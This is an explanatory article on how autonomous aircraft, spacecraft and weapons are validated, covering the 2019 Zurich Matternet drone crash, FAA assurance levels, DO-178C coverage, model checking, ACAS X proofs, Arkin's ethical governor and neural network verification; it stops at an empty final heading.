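# Safety validation of autonomous systems in aerospace and defence: mission rules, hardware interlocks and certification

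## What is being made safe, and how aircraft and weapons are approved

Safety validation of an autonomous aircraft, rocket, spacecraft or weapon means showing that the machine will not harm anyone it should not when no human is steering it from moment to moment. Civil aviation has very detailed methods for this, which engineers and regulators developed over decades for hand-written software. Some newer systems contain a *learned component*, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data (usually a neural network), and the established methods are poorly suited to such components.

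### A hospital drone in Zurich

On 9 May 2019 a Matternet M2, a four-rotor delivery drone weighing up to 13.2 kg, took off from a University of Zurich campus for the University Hospital. It was flying back empty after delivering blood samples for Swiss Post. Seventy-three seconds after take-off it hit the ground in a wood, near a group of playing children. Nobody was hurt. The Swiss Transportation Safety Investigation Board (STSB) reconstructed the flight from the drone's memory card, and its *Final Report No. 2390* is detailed enough to show three different safeguards on the aircraft.

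The drone's navigation system led it along fixed waypoints, and its pitch (how far the nose tips up or down) was limited to 20 degrees either way. The waypoints and the pitch limit are *mission rules*, which are written, checkable constraints on what a vehicle may do. Less than a minute into the flight, vibration grew in all three motion sensors, one sensor's readings diverged from those of the other two, and the drone began to speed up and slow down so violently that its pitch repeatedly exceeded the limit.

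It also had a *flight termination system*, equipment that ends a flight before the vehicle can endanger people. The M2's system melts a wire to release a spring-loaded parachute, stops the motors and sounds an alarm. The drone should then sink at 3 to 5 metres per second. In January 2019 the same system had brought another M2 down on Lake Zurich after a power fault in its GPS, and Aviation Today (2019) quoted the STSB's finding that the safety mechanisms had worked flawlessly. In May the system fired again and the parachute came out, but its rope broke. Forensic examiners found a sharp edge on the deformed rotor arm to which the rope had been anchored.

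The cut-off was also not fully separate from the autopilot. The flight controller ran two parallel estimates of the drone's motion and triggered the parachute if they disagreed by too much, so the software flying the drone also decided when to stop it. With only two estimates, the controller could detect a disagreement but not tell which estimate was wrong. A third would have let it isolate the bad signal. The drone carried three motion sensors, but its firmware could use only two of them, as the STSB pointed out in *Safety recommendation no. 589* (2023). The cut-off was therefore not separate enough to fully count as an *independent backstop*, meaning any mechanism separate from the autonomy that can stop it, disarm it or take over from it.

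The remaining safeguard was approval from the Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation, which Matternet needed to operate. According to Swissinfo, the office approved the company's modifications after the January landing, before flights resumed from 15 April. The May crash came 24 days after flights resumed and involved a different fault. An approval is a judgement made before the flight, so its worth depends on the evidence behind it.

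### How bad, and how often

Safety evidence for large civil aeroplanes starts with the consequences of failure. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sorts the ways a system can fail into five severity classes and sets a different maximum frequency for each. The probabilities below come from the FAA's advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024). The letters in the last column are the matching development assurance levels.

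| Severity | Typical effect | Allowed probability per flight hour | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually loss of the aeroplane | About 1 in a billion or less | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | About 1 in 10 million or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 or less | C |
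| Minor | Slight extra workload, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 or less (for reference only) | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | E |

The International Federation of Airworthiness explains where the one-in-a-billion figure comes from. The overall aim is less than one accident from system failures in 10 million flight hours. A typical large aircraft has perhaps 100 distinct failure conditions that could kill people, so each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or one in a billion flight hours.

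10⁻⁷ per hour ÷ 100 conditions = 10⁻⁹ per hour for each condition

A fleet of 1,000 aeroplanes of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, would fly 75 million hours. One failure condition exactly at the limit would cause an average of 0.075 accidents over the life of the fleet, so probably none. A hundred such conditions would cause an average of 7.5. The target for each condition therefore depends on the assumption that a typical aircraft has 100 of them, which is a round number rather than an actual count.

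Nor does the FAA treat the arithmetic as sufficient. No single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure looks on paper, and the numbers supplement engineering judgement without replacing it. (How far test flying could ever confirm such a small probability is a separate problem.)

Probabilities suit parts that wear out or break, but software does neither. A coding mistake is in every copy from the first day and takes effect whenever certain inputs trigger it. The FAA therefore separates *failures* from *errors*, which are mistakes people make in requirements, design or implementation. Engineers can find errors in a simple device by testing everything it does, but for a complex device they often cannot list every possible state or run all the tests needed.

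For such systems, the FAA accepts *development assurance*, which means planned activities that give adequate confidence that the developers found and corrected their errors. The work must be more rigorous when the possible consequences are worse. The *development assurance level* (DAL), the grade from A to E in the table, sets how much checking the developers must do and how much of it must come from someone other than the person who did the original work. A DAL is easy to misread as a probability of failure, but nobody has measured level A software and found that it goes wrong less than once in a billion hours.

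### Four standards, one pitch limit

Four industry documents carry most of this work. Suppose a company wants to build a much larger cargo drone with the same 20-degree pitch limit, and wants to certify it in the way that makers certify an airliner. (*Certification* is an authority's formal finding that a design meets the applicable safety rules.)

ARP4761A covers safety assessment. The company's engineers use its methods, such as fault trees, to work out what would happen if the pitch limit stopped working. If the drone could break up over a town, the failure is catastrophic. ARP4754B covers the development of the aircraft and its systems as a whole. The engineers follow it to turn the aircraft-level need into requirements for particular systems, assign the DAL (A in this example) and check that the requirements are complete and correct. DO-178C governs the software that applies the limit,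 and DO-254 governs the electronic hardware, such as a custom chip that processes the sensor readings.

The FAA recognises these documents as acceptable ways of showing compliance, but they are not law, and a company may propose another method. In practice, a company that does so has to persuade the regulator from scratch.

### From requirement to code to test

DO-178C works as a chain. Developers start from requirements that come down from the system level, refine them until a programmer can implement them directly, write the code, and test the code against the requirements. At each step they record which item answers to which. For the pitch limit, the requirement might be: "The software shall keep the commanded pitch between −20 and +20 degrees." Three more detailed requirements follow from it, one for requests above the band, one for requests below it and one for requests inside it. The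 code could be as short as this:

```
if request > 20:       command = 20
elif request < -20:    command = -20
else:                  command = request
```

Each line of code is linked to one of the detailed requirements and to at least one test. If a requirement limits a request to between −20 and 20, the tests check that 35 produces 20, −35 produces −20, and 8 stays at 8. A careful tester also checks exactly 20 and −20. An auditor can start at any point and follow the records in either direction.

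*Structural coverage* checks the tests themselves. While the tests run, a tool records which parts of the code they exercise. If the tester forgot the −35 case, the second line never runs and the tool flags it. The check can also reveal behaviour that nobody asked for. Suppose a programmer added a line for the workshop that switches the limit off in "bench mode", and it was left in the code. Every test based on the requirements would still pass, but the tool would show that the line never ran, and the auditor would find no requirement for it. The developers would then have to remove the line or justify it.

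The test coverage DO-178C requires depends on the software level. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage, which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a parachute should open if the system is armed *and* the sensor disagreement is above a threshold. Two tests with high disagreement satisfy level B, one with the system armed (the parachute opens) and one with it disarmed (the parachute stays shut). Both tests pass even if the programmer mistakenly set the threshold so low that the comparison is always true. Level A requires a third test, with the system armed and low disagreement, which reveals the error because the parachute opens when it should not. For a decision with ten independent conditions,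 modified condition/decision coverage needs as few as 11 tests, while trying every combination would take 1,024.

All of this is *verification*, which checks whether a system meets its requirements. *Validation* checks whether those requirements are the right ones, which matters in the pitch example because the three lines above limit only the command. Gusts, vibration or a bad sensor could still pitch the aircraft itself past 20 degrees, so a drone could have flawless records for this code and still swing about as the one in Zurich did.

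### Where a neural network breaks the chain

In April 2021 a joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, published a review of how well these standards apply to machine learning, the SAE report AIR6988, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*. EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* (2021) describes the review as a gap analysis, meant to establish why existing standards cannot be relied on for machine learning. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by three aircraft industry engineers, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, summarises the committee's concerns and explains in detail where the chain fails.

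If the component is a neural network that finds a landing pad in a camera image, rather than a pitch limit, engineers can still write "the system shall detect the pad". But no one writes the detailed requirements that say what a pad looks like in rain, at dusk or half under snow. The network learns this in training from thousands of labelled images. Leaving an unusual kind of picture out of the set is roughly equivalent to leaving out a requirement, but a reviewer has no blank line in a document to notice.

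Tracing also fails, because training produces a long list of numbers, the weights, and no engineer can point to one of them and name the requirement it serves. Engineers cannot treat the weights like the data tables in conventional avionics software, because a single weight means nothing apart from the others, whereas an entry in, say, an engine-performance table means something by itself and can be compared with the engine.

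Structural coverage fails in the most striking way. A typical layer of a network multiplies its inputs by the weights, adds a constant and sets negative results to zero:

output = max(0, W × input + b)

The same few lines of code do this for every image, and every neuron takes part in the calculation to some degree. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that a single test case can therefore reach 100% coverage. A network with random weights, which could not find a landing pad at all, would pass this check as easily as a well-trained one. The check exposed the bench-mode line in the earlier example because that line never ran, but a network's unwanted behaviour has no separate line of code to find in this way.

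It is difficult to predict how a trained model will respond to inputs unlike those in its training data. According to the same source, the problem is not randomness, because a trained model responds consistently to similar inputs. The committee also lists the difficulty of explaining a network's outputs, and of feeding statistically uncertain results into conventional systems that require definite ones. Bezzecchi and colleagues also worry that a network trained on powerful computers may behave slightly differently on the less powerful hardware inside an aircraft.

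They conclude that traditional development assurance is not sufficient on its own. It still works for the ordinary code and chips around the network, but it doesn't establish whether the network learned the right thing. Both the FAA and its European counterpart, EASA, have endorsed these concerns. The same committee is drafting a standard, ED-324/ARP6983, to fill the gap. *AI-based Tooling* (2026), a set of slides from the Linux safety project ELISA, lists the standard for publication at the end of 2026. The gap has had practical effects. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) wrote in *ML meets aerospace* that commercial aircraft then carried no AI components, even in their entertainment systems.

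### Other routes to approval

Not every aircraft goes through the whole chain. When Matternet sought American approval for the M2, the FAA had no airworthiness standards for such an aircraft and wrote some for it. The proposed criteria, published in the Federal Register (2020), set outcomes to achieve and relied heavily on testing the complete aircraft, whereas traditional certification verifies design requirements component by component. Matternet would have to fly the drone across its whole operating range, with a pilot of only average skill, and finish every test flight without losing control, leaving the permitted area or making an emergency landing outside the recovery zone. It would also have to deliberately induce likely failures and show that the drone stayed under control and within bounds. The FAA kept separate criteria for software and cyber security, so approval did not depend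 on test results alone. Aviation Week's *FAA Awards Type Certification For Matternet M2 Drone* reports that the whole evaluation took four years and ended in September 2022.

That route was based on the aircraft's size and complexity. A 13 kg drone that flies below 400 feet can do far less damage than an airliner, and it is cheap enough to fly repeatedly until its weaknesses show. Most machines whose failure would be catastrophic can do much more damage and are too expensive to test this way.

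Armed forces and defence ministries, rather than civil regulators, approve their own weapons and aircraft. They often borrow the civil standards, and a responsible official can formally accept a risk that the engineers have not removed.

Whichever route is used, people disagree about what safety should mainly depend on when part of the system has learned its behaviour. Some would rely on mathematical proof that the system keeps to its written rules under every condition the analysis covers. Some would add a simple, separate mechanism that can stop the autonomy or override any of its outputs. Others would extend development assurance to the data and the training, so that errors are found before the system flies. Others would test the complete system in the conditions it will meet and approve it only for uses that the test evidence supports.

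## Checking decision software against written mission rules

Tests can only sample what decision software does. A drone may have to react to other aircraft, air traffic control and its own faults, and these events can occur in more orders than anyone has time to test. *Autonomous Agent Behaviour Modelled in PRISM* (2016), a case study of an uncrewed aircraft, notes that simulation can stay close to the real implementation but cannot cover every case, while *model checking* examines every possible behaviour of a finite model of the software. Supporters of model checking accept having to work from a model because the dangerous sequence of events is often one that no tester thought of. They then have to show that the model resembles the software and that the logical formula expresses the written rule.

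### From a sentence to a formula

Take a simplified collision rule: if an aircraft approaches head-on, turn right until clear. *Temporal logic*, a notation for statements about how things change over time, puts it in one line:

□ ( headOn → ( turnRight U clear ) )

Each of the three words stands for a condition that is true or false at any moment. The box □ means "at every moment from now on", so the rule applies for the whole flight. The arrow means "if the left side is true, the right side must be true". U means "until", so turnRight must stay true until clear becomes true. Two other common symbols are ◇, which means "at some moment from now on", and ¬, which means "not".

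The formula specifies details that the English leaves open. The standard U requires clear to become true eventually, so if the other aircraft never gets out of the way, the drone breaks the rule even if it keeps turning right. An engineer who finds this too strict can choose a weaker "until" that also accepts turning right forever. The formula also requires the drone to turn the instant headOn becomes true, which no real aircraft can do, so a usable version would allow for a delay.

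### How a model checker searches

The checker needs a model of the software as well as the rule. Suppose the drone can fly left, straight or right, its sensor reports either a head-on aircraft or a clear path, and its navigation module outputs a request for left, straight or right. That gives 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 possible *states*. The checker begins at the starting state, follows every step the model allows, records each state it visits and stops when it finds no new ones. SPIN, a widely used model checker, negates the rule and searches for a run that satisfies the negation. If no such run exists, the rule holds for the whole model. If one does, SPIN returns it as a *counterexample*, a step-by-step account of how the software breaks the rule.

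For a controller that simply obeys its latest message, the counterexample might be:

1. The drone flies straight with a clear path.
2. The sensor reports an aircraft head-on, and the drone turns right.
3. The navigation module notices that the drone is off course and asks for a left turn.
4. The drone turns left while the other aircraft is still ahead.

The engineer can make the controller ignore navigation requests until the path is clear, then run the check again. The main difficulty is the number of possible states, which doubles with every extra yes-or-no variable. Adding twenty of these variables turns 18 states into almost 19 million. Engineers keep the search manageable by leaving things out of the model, but the check can then miss errors in the parts they left out.

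### Remote Agent

In May 1999 NASA put a program called the Remote Agent in control of Deep Space 1, a probe built to test new technology. The program planned the probe's activities, carried them out and diagnosed faults. NASA researchers had checked part of it two years earlier. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes that check and what went wrong in space.

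The 1997 team worked on the Executive, the component that runs the tasks in a plan. They reduced about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model, which took around 12 person-weeks, and then spent about a week on the checking. One of the two rules they checked was:

□ ( propertyBroken → ◇ tasksInformed )

A "property" here is a condition that a task relies on, such as a camera being switched on. If it stops holding, the program must eventually inform every task that depends on it. SPIN found five errors, and the developers acknowledged that testing would not have found them. Four came from tasks running at the same time and interrupting each other in unexpected ways. One of these was in a monitoring task that was supposed to sleep until something changed:

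1. The task checks a counter and sees that nothing has changed.
2. Something changes, and the program sends the wake-up signal.
3. The task, which has already decided to sleep, goes to sleep and misses the signal.

The researchers suggested blocking interruptions between the check and the sleep.

Less than a day after taking control of the probe, the Remote Agent failed to execute a command. Two of its tasks were each waiting for a signal from the other, because another part of the Executive had the same kind of gap between checking and sleeping. More than 300 hours of system-level testing on the ground had never triggered the fault. The engineers stopped the experiment, found the cause that day and completed the remaining objectives that Friday. They wrote a patch but did not send it to the probe, because they had not tested it enough and thought the fault was very unlikely to recur.

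This is good evidence that model checking finds errors that testing misses, but the 1997 check could not have prevented the failure, because programmers wrote the faulty code after the check ended. The researchers also tried to find the flight error over a weekend, knowing only that it involved communication between two parts of the program. One group read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines, which were easier to spot because they resembled the 1997 error. A second group modelled those lines, and the checker reported the deadlock. People had therefore narrowed the search a great deal before the checker ran. Havelund and colleagues also simplified the code informally in 1997, without proving that the smaller model preserved every error in it.

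### A software pilot and the Rules of the Air

Regulators examine human pilots on the Rules of the Air, so one way to assess a software pilot is to check its decisions against the same rules. Webster, Fisher and colleagues did this for three of the British rules in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*. Two aircraft approaching head-on must each turn right. An aircraft near an aerodrome must make all its turns to the left unless told otherwise. No aircraft may taxi without permission.

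The first two rules can conflict if another aircraft approaches head-on near an aerodrome. The researchers' formula applies the left-turn rule only when no object is approaching, so the head-on rule takes priority. This priority is sensible, but the researchers had to choose it before they could run the checker.

Their first model had a decision-maker that exchanged messages with a sensor unit, a navigation unit and air traffic control. The sensor and navigation units could raise alerts at any moment, so the checker tried the alerts in every order. The model left out the physical surroundings, the flight controls and the aircraft itself. The decision-maker satisfied all three rules. The team then wrote a more capable version with 44 plans as a *rational agent*, a program organised around stored beliefs, goals and plans. They checked it against the same rules with a tool made for such programs.

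*Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, a later paper by Webster, Cameron and colleagues, extended the list to 23 properties. The researchers interviewed experts to find requirements for airmanship, the good sense that pilots are expected to show beyond following the rules. Model checking showed that one version of the agent broke a requirement, so the team traced and corrected the error, then checked again. They also added distances to the model and verified that the agent would always stay at least 500 feet from an intruding aircraft.

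Most of these checks show that the agent decides correctly given the information it has. In the head-on rule, "object approaching" means only that the sensor unit has reported an approaching object. If the sensor misses the other aircraft, the agent can obey its formula and still collide. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) calls this type of analysis necessary but not sufficient.

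The method is also hard to extend to the whole rulebook, which is about 15,000 words long. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) describes formalising all of it as impractical. Some rules depend on what is likely or on what another pilot intends. A programmer can always replace a vague term with something a computer can test, but the replacement may mean something else. *Automating UAV Flight Readiness Approval using Goal-Directed Answer Set Programming* (2022) encodes a ban on flying model aircraft in a "careless or reckless manner" as a check for previous violations. This check would pass a reckless beginner with no violations and fail anyone with a past violation, however carefully they now fly.

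Language models can draft formulas from English rules, which could save much of the labour. But a mistranslated rule can still be perfectly valid logic. Webster and colleagues point out that the position of the box matters:

□ ( approaching → turnRight )

approaching → □ turnRight

The first formula requires a right turn whenever an aircraft is approaching. The second applies only if one is approaching at the start of the flight, and then requires the drone to keep turning right forever. If every flight in the model starts with no aircraft approaching, the second formula is true whatever the drone does later, so a checker would pass a controller that always turned left. One way to catch this mistake is to run the checker on a deliberately faulty controller and confirm that it reports a violation.

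### Proofs about moving aircraft

Distance and speed vary continuously, so a complete list of positions would be infinite. Proofs about collisions therefore need a different method, and the most detailed example concerns ACAS X, which the FAA developed as a successor to the collision avoidance system on today's airliners. ACAS X tells pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. It takes its advice from a very large table of scores, which an optimisation program calculated by weighing the risk of collision against the nuisance of unnecessary alerts. (Researchers have also compressed such tables into neural networks, which need other kinds of proof.)

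For *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues worked with the system's developers. They defined a near collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. For each piece of advice the system gives, they identified a *safe region*, a set of positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advice will avoid a near collision. They proved this with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion.

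A simple case shows how the geometry works. Suppose ACAS X tells a pilot in level flight to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. The model assumes an upward acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity, about 8.04 feet per second squared. The minimum height gained after *t* seconds is:

height = ½ × 8.04 × t², for the first 3.1 seconds

height = 25t − 39, after that

The aircraft climbs 100 feet in about 5.55 seconds. If an intruder is flying level at the aircraft's original height and the two are closing at 800 feet per second, they must start more than 5.55 × 800 + 500 = 4,940 feet apart. If the pilot stays level for five seconds before reacting, the minimum distance rises to 8,940 feet. The researchers' model is stricter because it allows for the pilot accelerating the wrong way during the delay.

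The team then compared the safe regions with the advice at all 648,591,384,375 points in the table. With an assumed reaction time of three seconds, 97.7% of the points either had safe advice or had no available advice that could be proved safe. At the other 2.3%, about 15 billion points, the table's advice fell outside the safe region even though a provably safe alternative existed. These percentages are shares of table entries, so they do not measure how often a real flight would receive bad advice.

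In one of these cases, the pilot's aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute. An intruder 4,000 feet away and 1,200 feet higher is descending at the same rate, and the two are closing at 180 feet per second. If neither changed course, they would pass about 1,000 feet apart vertically. The table's advice is "do not climb", but a pilot who levelled off immediately would pass within 67 feet of the intruder about 22 seconds later. The researchers traced the problem largely to the table's poor estimate of when the aircraft would meet, and the developers began to improve that part of the system.

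Many of the other cases were less serious, because ACAS X can change its advice a second later. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, therefore also accepted advice that a later instruction could still correct. The number of counterexamples fell from about 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumptions about the pilot. Simulation can also find this kind of problem, and the ACAS X team had already used it to find a similar "do not climb" case.

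The proof covers the safe regions, not ACAS X as a whole. Jeannin and colleagues describe their comparison with the table as a thorough test rather than a verification, because the system blends the scores of neighbouring points in flight and they had not checked the blended results. They also assumed perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions and an intruder that flew in a straight line at constant speed. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021), Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer removed the straight-line assumption by treating the encounter as a game in which the intruder can also manoeuvre. They proved that the pilot can always avoid a near collision if the encounter starts in a suitable region and the intruder's manoeuvres stay within set limits. Without such limits, a more agile intruder could always force a collision.

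### What a proof counts for in certification

DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the software standard DO-178C, sets out when developers can use formal methods in place of some reviews and tests. The notation must have a precise mathematical meaning, and the method must be *sound*, meaning it never reports a property as true when it might be false. Developers must also justify every assumption behind the analysis.

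The tests in the previous section checked the pitch limit for a handful of requests, while a proof could show that the command stays within the limit for every possible request. The proof would also fail if the forgotten "bench mode" were still in the code, provided the analysis included the switch for that mode. Structural coverage can't be measured without test runs, so when a proof replaces tests, DO-333 calls instead for evidence that the analysis fully covers each requirement, that the set of requirements is complete, and that the code contains no unintended data flows or leftover functions. Developers still have to run some tests on the actual computer, because a proof about source code does not show that the compiled program works on its hardware.

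The informal simplifications in the Remote Agent model would therefore need a stronger justification to qualify for this credit. The credit also covers only verification, and software that met the wrong requirements has contributed to real accidents. According to *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, existing standards on formal methods contain relatively little about autonomous operation.

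### Rules of engagement

Military rules of engagement state when forces may use their weapons. The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed putting such rules into an *ethical governor*, a component that checks every proposed attack before the weapon can fire. He developed the idea in his book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). The governor permits an attack only if some rule requires it and no rule forbids it. In temporal logic, that is roughly:

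□ ( fire → ( required ∧ ¬forbidden ) )

The symbol ∧ means "and". If neither condition is clearly met, the weapon does not fire. When an attack passes this check, the governor searches for the combination of weapon and aim point that would do the least harm to civilians, and blocks the attack if the expected harm is still above a set limit.

Rules about measurable things are fairly easy to encode. A weapon can compare its position with a permitted area, check the time against an authorised window, or block firing within a set distance of a listed hospital. These checks are much like the rule that a rocket's predicted impact point must not cross a safety line.

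Proportionality is much harder. The law of armed conflict forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. There is no agreed unit for comparing the two, and the value of destroying a bridge can change within an hour if the enemy retreats. A programmer could write a table that allows more expected civilian deaths for more valuable targets, and a model checker could prove that the weapon never exceeds those limits. But a commander would still have to decide whether the numbers were acceptable for each attack, and critics of the governor argue that nobody can make that judgement properly in advance.

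Arkin replies that people can set the limits beforehand, and that a machine will not break them out of fear or anger. This is a good argument for using the governor as an extra restraint. A rule against firing near hospitals could prevent some unlawful attacks even if the rest of the law is impossible to encode. It is a much weaker argument for letting the governor decide that an attack is lawful, because the limits may not suit the situation and the governor depends on other software to recognise civilians. If that software mistakes a farmer for a soldier, the governor can apply every rule correctly and still permit an attack on him.

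## Proving properties of the neural network itself

In newer systems, neural networks often recognise people, aircraft and runways, and some also select the system's actions. Engineers can't trace a network's weights to requirements, but a trained network is a fixed formula, so mathematicians can prove properties of it. They can now do this for much larger networks than in 2017. Deciding what to prove about a network that processes images has been harder than extending the proofs to larger networks.

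### Two cases for every unit

Many networks consist mainly of *rectified linear units*, or ReLUs. A ReLU outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so its graph is a straight line on either side of zero. If engineers knew which side of zero every unit's input was on, the whole network would reduce to ordinary linear equations, and standard software could find its largest possible output. Because they don't know, they may have to consider both cases for every unit. With *n* units there are up to 2ⁿ combinations, about a million for 20 units and 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network.

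A two-unit network shows how to avoid some of this work. Let *x* be a drone's sideways position in metres, negative to the left of the runway centreline and positive to the right. The network calculates the drone's distance from the line:

a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, −x)

output = a + b

Suppose we want to prove that the output never exceeds 12 when *x* is between −10 and 10. *Interval bound propagation* passes the range of possible values through the network one layer at a time. Here *a* and *b* each lie between 0 and 10, so the method bounds the output between 0 and 20. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property. An output of 20 would require the drone to be 10 metres to the right and 10 metres to the left at the same time, but the method doesn't rule this out because it treats *a* and *b* as unrelated.

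Splitting the first unit into its two cases fixes the problem. If *x* is positive, *b* is zero, and if *x* is negative, *a* is zero. The output is at most 10 in both cases. Two units have four combinations in principle, but two cases are enough here because the first unit's case determines the second's.

We can also bound each unit with a sloping line instead of a fixed number. Over this range, *a* is never more than 0.5x + 5 and *b* is never more than −0.5x + 5. When we add these bounds, the *x* terms cancel, which gives a bound of exactly 10 without any splitting. In deeper networks the lines fit less closely and the gaps accumulate from layer to layer, so the best current tools use sloping bounds first and split units only where the bounds are too loose to settle the answer.

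### ACAS Xu

The standard test case comes from ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for uncrewed aircraft. It advises turns instead of climbs and descents, using a lookup table that took up more than 2 GB. Certified aircraft computers may not have that much memory to spare, so researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 MB.

Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers and takes five inputs: the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks the system uses. The network scores each of five options: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. The system chooses the option with the lowest score.

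Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties that these networks should have and built a tool, Reluplex, to search for counterexamples, which here are inputs that violate a property. The tool first looks for values that satisfy the linear equations, even if some ReLUs have outputs that don't match their inputs, and then repairs the mismatches. It splits a unit into two cases only after five repairs. Often, splitting about a tenth of the units left only one possible case for each of the others. Some of the results were:

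| Property, simplified | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the "clear of conflict" score stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours for the proofs |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | Proved | 7.8 and 3.5 hours |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
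| If vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11.1 hours |

The violation in the last row was a real disagreement between the network and the lookup table. Simulations had already revealed it, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Another property failed on 35 networks. It required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst option when the intruder is distant and slow. The team later accepted this behaviour because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. Engineers still have to decide whether a counterexample shows a fault in the network or in the requirement.

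These solving times are now outdated. VNN-COMP, an annual competition for tools that verify neural networks, includes 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks, drawn from the original ten properties. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools solved all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per question. The properties held in 139 cases and failed in 47. However, the ten properties cover only part of what the table does. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) notes that such proofs do not establish that a network agrees with the original policy over the whole input space.

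### Following the aircraft through an encounter

Each of those properties concerns one answer from one network. In flight, the system gives new advice every second, the aircraft turns, and the next advice depends on the aircraft's new position. An analysis that includes this motion is called *closed-loop*.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the complete system prevents near collisions. They gave it every advantage, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that turned exactly as advised, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed. They worked backwards from the collision:

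1. Start with the two aircraft within 500 feet horizontally and with no vertical separation.
2. Calculate where they could have been one second earlier.
3. Keep only the positions from which the networks would have given the advice that led here.
4. Repeat until no positions remain, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system starts to give advice.

Reaching the outer limit in step 4 means an ordinary encounter can end in a near collision. To make step 3 manageable, Bak and Tran rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid, so they only had to run the networks on a finite list of inputs instead of reasoning about ReLUs.

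Bak and Tran usually found an unsafe encounter in less than a minute, and the original networks, without any rounding, failed in the same encounters. In one, the drone was too slow to get out of a fast intruder's way, even though it began to turn as soon as the intruder came within range. Another is more worrying because the system turned the drone back into danger when it was already moving away from the intruder's path. In a third, the advice switched from "weak left" to "strong right" seconds before the collision. At that moment the intruder's direction passed the point directly behind the drone, where the angle jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, and Bak and Tran suspect this jump caused the failure.

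The researchers proved the rounded system safe when the drone flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, which is faster than airliners cruise. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. At 964 feet per second, they found another near collision. They also proved safety for one pair of slow, fixed speeds, but real aircraft change speed.

Random simulation would have missed most of this. With both aircraft at the same height, 1.5 million simulated encounters produced about 17 near collisions on average. When the vertical gap was closing, the average for the same number of encounters was 0.07, or about one near collision in 21 million encounters. The search looks for any bad encounter, however rare, so it does not measure how often real flights would go wrong. But it undermines the idea that proofs about single answers are enough, because it tested the same 45 networks.

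### Larger networks

ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000 parameters each. The 2026 competition also included much larger networks. Most of its questions about images concerned *local robustness*, meaning that no small change to the pixels of a given image changes the network's answer. The table gives the share of questions the best tool settled within the time limit.

| Task | Parameters | Questions | Settled |
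|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu turn advice | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Predicting the remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000–262,000 | 62 | 100% |
| Steering a taxiing aircraft, with an image generator attached | 203,000 | 60 | 100% |
| Reading traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 80% |
| Sorting small photographs into 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| Sorting small photographs into 200 classes | 3.6 million | 200 | 89% |
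| Sorting large photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 100% |

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94%. It had also won the previous year's competition, described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

A question counts as settled whether the property is proved or violated, and 1,182 of those 3,164 answers were violations, including every settled question about traffic signs. The percentages also depend on who chose the questions. For the two sets of small photographs, the proposers removed the easiest ones beforehand. Difficulty depends on more than the network's size, because a tiny change to an image may leave most units in one case even in a huge network.

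Networks trained specifically to make proofs easier are a better guide to what robustness proofs can achieve, but their results are too low for landing an aircraft. One such network correctly classified 84% of the test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. For 66% of the images, α,β-CROWN could also prove that the answer stayed correct when every pixel changed by up to 2 steps on a 255-step scale. With changes of up to 8 steps, a similar network classified 57% of the images correctly, and the proof succeeded for 35%.

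### Errors in the proof

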